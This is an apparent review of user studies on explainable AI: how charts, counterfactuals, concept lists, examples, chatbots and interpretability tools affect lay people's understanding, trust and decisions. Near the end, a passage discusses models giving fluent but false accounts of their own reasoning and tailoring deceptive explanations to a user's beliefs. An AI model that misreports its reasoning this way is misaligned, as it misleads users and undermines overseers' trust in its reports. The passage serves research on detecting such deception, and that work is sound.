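In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explained an AI system, with and without text from a language model. The text raised people's sense that they understood by 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes, and their trust by 0.39. The gain in felt understanding accounted for the gain in trust. But both measures are self-ratings, so people who liked the text may have given higher marks for both.

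Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared confidence with accuracy. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then an explanation, either a written rationale or a map of the important parts of the picture. Participants could change their answer at each stage and earned more money for correct answers.

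| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy without making them more confident. The explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate, though the sample was small. This result fits earlier findings summarised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which people tended to believe long written explanations that seemed plausible without checking their facts or logic.

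### Filling the gaps in an explanation

People can also misread an explanation that seems clear. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. Each 70- to 90-minute interview concerned Alex, who wants a higher credit limit. A small neural network had computed his score of 31 from six entries, such as the share of his payments made on time.

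The participants studied three common types of explanation, one at a time. An importance list showed how much each entry had raised or lowered Alex's score. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score. A set of curves, one per entry, showed how his score would change if only that entry varied.

For each explanation, the researchers asked the same four questions and told people to answer using only that explanation. No explanation contained the answers to all four. The table shows how many of the nine people drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

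| Question | Importance list | Smallest changes | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which entries affected the score most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this entry help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

People generally read the explanation correctly when it contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they rarely noticed, and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. One participant reasoned that the entries with negative contributions must have been too low, so Alex should increase them. By that reasoning, if having six loans had lowered Alex's score, he should take out a seventh.

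All nine used the curves to rank the entries, for instance by treating the steepest curve as the most important. A steep curve means the score would change a lot if the entry changed. If Alex pays on time about as often as other applicants do, his payment record may explain little of the difference between his score and theirs, even though his score would drop sharply if he stopped paying. All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

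Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", after the programmers' term "leaky abstraction". An explanation hides most of the details of how a program produced it, and it leaks when a reader needs those details to know which conclusions are justified. An explanation can be leaky even if every number in it is accurate, and it can be leaky for one question but not for another. The term is unrelated to concept leakage, in which a feature named after one concept carries information about another.

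### Why more explanations did not help

The researchers next put all three explanations on one screen, which together contained the answers to all four questions. Participants often stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One had ranked the entries from the curves and, when the importance list seemed to match, concluded that this method was correct. Another couldn't make sense of the importance list and ignored it.

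A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question did not reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant read the importance list and still thought the entries in the smallest set of changes must be the important ones. Another insisted, "I would rather use ICE to find the information," referring to the curves by their technical name, individual conditional expectation. The chatbot had given them the right information but had not told them why their earlier conclusion was unjustified.

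Research on teaching has similarly found that students often keep a misconception after reading the correct account, and are more likely to give it up if the text states the misconception, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. Xuan and colleagues used this approach to build a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. If not, it tells the user why and shows one that can.

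For example, someone looking at the curves might ask which entry matters most. The chatbot replies that each curve comes from varying one entry and doesn't measure how much that entry contributed to the current score, then shows the importance list. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary programs calculate the explanations, so the model has fewer chances to make up figures.

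### Testing the guide on 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom had little knowledge of AI. Half saw importance lists and half saw curves. Within each half, one group got the list or curve with a brief note about its purpose. A second group could also talk to a version of the chatbot that pointed out unjustified conclusions but explained nothing else. The third group used the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

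Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance list, answerable | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
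| Importance list, not answerable | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, not answerable | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

The full Navigator improved accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 37 percentage points for the importance list and 44 for the curves. The odds of a correct answer were nearly five times as high for the list and nearly eight times as high for the curves. The Navigator also improved accuracy on the answerable questions about the curves by 13 points, so people had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

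People who used a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no comparison group spent that extra time on something else. Extra time can't explain why the full Navigator did better than the version that only pointed out limits, because those two groups took almost the same time. A greater concern is that the researchers had prepared the chatbot with the misreadings from their interviews and then tested people on the same kinds of question, so the results may not carry over to mistakes that nobody anticipated.

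Even with the Navigator, people missed more than a third of the gaps. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations, so these ratings were little guide to how much people had learned. People who were only told about the limits of the importance list read it more accurately than people who had no chatbot, but rated the same list as less detailed.

### How many concepts people can use

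An explanation made of familiar concepts may be easier to read than a curve, but only if people can keep track of the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that sorts photographs into scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. Each scene's score is the sum of the weights of the concepts in the picture. One explanation for "bedroom" has 37 concepts, including a bed, which adds 4.2, a windowpane, which adds 0.8, and a sofa, which subtracts 1.3. A picture with only these three concepts scores 3.7, but a person who overlooks the sofa will calculate 5.0.

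Researchers recruited 125 people online, who on average had heard of machine learning or knew the basics. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in each picture. A program used their ticks to update the scores of four possible scenes. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per picture | Model's prediction found |
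| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | Not tested | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When given more concepts, people took longer and overlooked a larger share of those in the picture. The researchers chose only pictures for which the correct ticks led to the model's prediction, so the errors came from people's ticks. Guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time. People given concepts did at most slightly better than people given example pictures, and the difference could be due to chance, since standard deviations were above 20 points in every group. For the three concept groups, the last column is based on the scene that scored highest according to people's ticks. It therefore measures how well they could use the explanation, which may differ from how well they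 could predict the model unaided.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based partly on what participants said they preferred. When they saw how accurate explanations of different lengths were, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The study doesn't show that understanding fails above 32 concepts, and recognition was already poor at 32. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts in their tests of bottleneck models, which looks sensible compared with the 112 in the original bird model.

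Short explanations can also change with the labelled pictures used to produce them. For the same model, the top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection of pictures, but "plaything" and "road" with another. A reader who sees only one list can't tell how much it depends on the collection.

### Examples that reveal mistakes

Well-chosen pictures can help people without requiring them to add up concepts. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The 98 participants were native English speakers, and the study treated them as having no knowledge of the script. They saw 36 digits, each with the model's classification and three examples from the class it had chosen, and judged whether the model was right. Half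 of the classifications were wrong.

The usual method shows the examples that the model treats as most similar to the new digit. If the model has mistaken an untidy 4 for a 6, this method may find three untidy 6s that look much like it, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Ford and Keane instead chose examples that were typical of the class. They made a standard image P for each class by taking the median of every pixel, and then looked for examples N with the smallest value of

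L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where each Mᵢ is a mask that picks out a region important for recognising the class, and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. Next to three typical 6s, an untidy 4 looks out of place.

People who saw the typical examples judged the model correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the most similar ones. They misjudged it 17% of the time, compared with 21%. (The other answers presumably fell in the middle of the five-point scale.) They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They were more suspicious of the model's errors but no more suspicious of its correct answers.

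But they did not rate the examples as significantly more helpful, or report significantly more trust or satisfaction. A developer who chose between the two methods by asking users which they liked would have missed the difference. The images were clean and centred. No group judged the digits without examples, so the study doesn't measure how much having examples helps.

Explanations can also be drawings. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) turn a photograph into a few lines that emphasise the concepts behind a prediction. They report that these sketches were quicker to interpret than heat maps and helped lay people diagnose skin lesions. Because a separate process adjusts each sketch to resemble the photograph and fit the predicted label, a convincing sketch is weak evidence of how the classifier reached its answer.

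### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

Tasks and explanations vary too much for a single experiment to show whether explanations help in general. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from studies with 4,589 participants. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without support, but explanations added little to the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

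An average can hide tasks where explanations help a lot. Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments, one with 100 people on visual puzzles and one with 80 people on logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. In both, the AI's answer was right for six of the ten questions each person saw. A person's accuracy therefore depends on how often they accept a right answer (A) and how often they replace a wrong one with the right one (R):

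accuracy = 0.6A + 0.4R

Someone who always copied the AI would have A = 100%, R = 0% and an accuracy of 60%. The table shows how groups of 20 people did with different kinds of support.

| Task | Support | A | R | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | AI's answer and its written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
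| Logic | AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | AI's answer and its written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic | AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic | AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support could be due to chance. On the logic questions, the AI's written explanations improved accuracy by 24 percentage points, and only the people who had them did better than they would have by always copying the AI. One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check.

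People rated their understanding of the AI's explanations almost as highly on the puzzles (4.1 out of 5) as on the logic questions (4.4), so the ratings did little to predict where the explanations would help. Even the most successful group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The results of other studies also differ. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports, and their final decisions agreed with experts' more often when they saw an explanation. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* studied a personnel selection task and found what its title states.

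Most of these experiments test people on their first encounter with a system. An earlier meta-analysis found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because it takes too little account of human learning. Over many cases, for example, people might learn when the AI's advice tends to be wrong. But they would need to find out the right answers, and a clerk who refuses a loan may never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

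### Looking inside a language model

Another approach is to teach people how a model works before they judge its answers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapted two research methods for this purpose. The first, the logit lens, relies on the step in which a language model turns its final activation into scores for possible next words. It applies that step to earlier layers, which roughly shows which words would score highest if the model stopped there. The second, activation patching, copies an activation from one text into the model's processing of another to test whether this affects the output.

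In PatchLens, a user can enter two sentences that stop just before the name of a city, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. For each sentence, PatchLens shows a grid of layers and positions, with each activation displayed as the word it is closest to. The user can then drag an activation from the first grid to the second. Dragging one activation at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B changes the model's answer for the Colosseum from "Rome" to "Paris".

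Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students without a background in machine learning research used the logit lens by running short pieces of code. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One participant entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several intermediate layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

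This may reflect a stereotype about women's jobs, but it could also be specific to that list of words. Finding out would require many prompts with different jobs and wordings, and a way to summarise the results. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another student produced more graphs than they had time to read. After the workshop, some students felt more able to explain how language models produce text, while those who had been the most confident at the start felt less able.

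In the main study, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that shows the parts of a small language model as it runs. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain each topic.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rating out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
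| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental effort out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The Transformer Explainer group scored 1.22 points higher than the PatchLens group, but the difference was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so a substantial advantage for Transformer Explainer is possible, while a large one for PatchLens is unlikely. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and excluding that question reduces the gap to 0.91 points. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

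The two groups' self-ratings were similar, with a slight difference in the opposite direction. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), so the self-ratings were somewhat informative. But 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on every topic, and it is unclear whether the others could tell which topics they understood.

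Users of the two tools differed most clearly in what they tried. PatchLens users often took a question from the tutorial and changed its content. For example, the tutorial used a sentence about a favourite colour to show that the model knows only what is in the prompt, and one person rewrote it to ask about a favourite pet. The difference arose partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. People who wrote prompts were experimenting, but the study didn't check whether they drew the right conclusions.

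It also did not test whether they would use a chatbot more wisely afterwards. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on this. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a model works and its limitations did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at rephrasing their questions and judging the answers.

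### Explanation by dialogue

Unlike a tutorial, a language model can adapt to the person it is talking to. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models actively teach people how the models work. In such a conversation, the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers clarifications without being asked. The user in turn gets better at predicting what the model will do.

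One proposed example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, name a new chess concept, and design puzzles just beyond what the player can already solve. The player could ask about each move, whereas the grandmasters in the real experiment had only fixed puzzles and solutions. A tutor that filled in the missing steps might help club players understand some of AlphaZero's concepts, though nobody has tested this.

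This example and the others in the paper are hypothetical. The paper argues for a research programme and does not report a user study of the method. Other work offers some indirect support: the 2022 survey of user studies found that interactive explanations improved understanding, and the Explanation Navigator corrected misreadings through conversation. But the Navigator explained a separate model using figures that other programs had calculated, and a model that explains itself has no such check unless someone provides one.

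A model's explanation of its own behaviour can be fluent but wrong, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had worked out differently. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns against treating such explanations as reliable evidence of how a model works. It adds that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes, so two people who ask about the same behaviour may get different ones. A model that has information about a user's beliefs could also make a false explanation more convincing by fitting it to them.

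Kim and colleagues accept that dialogue is unsuitable for a model that successfully deceives people, and that examining the model's internals may be better when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by changing a model's activations while it explains what it is doing, then checking whether its explanation fits the change. This might expose a false explanation, but it requires access to the model and the skill to alter it. For ordinary users, they propose that the model end the conversation with a written summary that others can read and criticise.

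Explanation through dialogue is difficult to test because every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users to some extent, but consider results on real tasks essential. In one possible experiment, some people would talk to a model about how it answers a certain type of question, while others would talk to a version told to give a plausible but false account. Both groups would rate their understanding and then predict the first model's answers to new questions. If both groups gave similar ratings but the first group predicted better, the dialogue would have taught people something that their ratings did not reflect.
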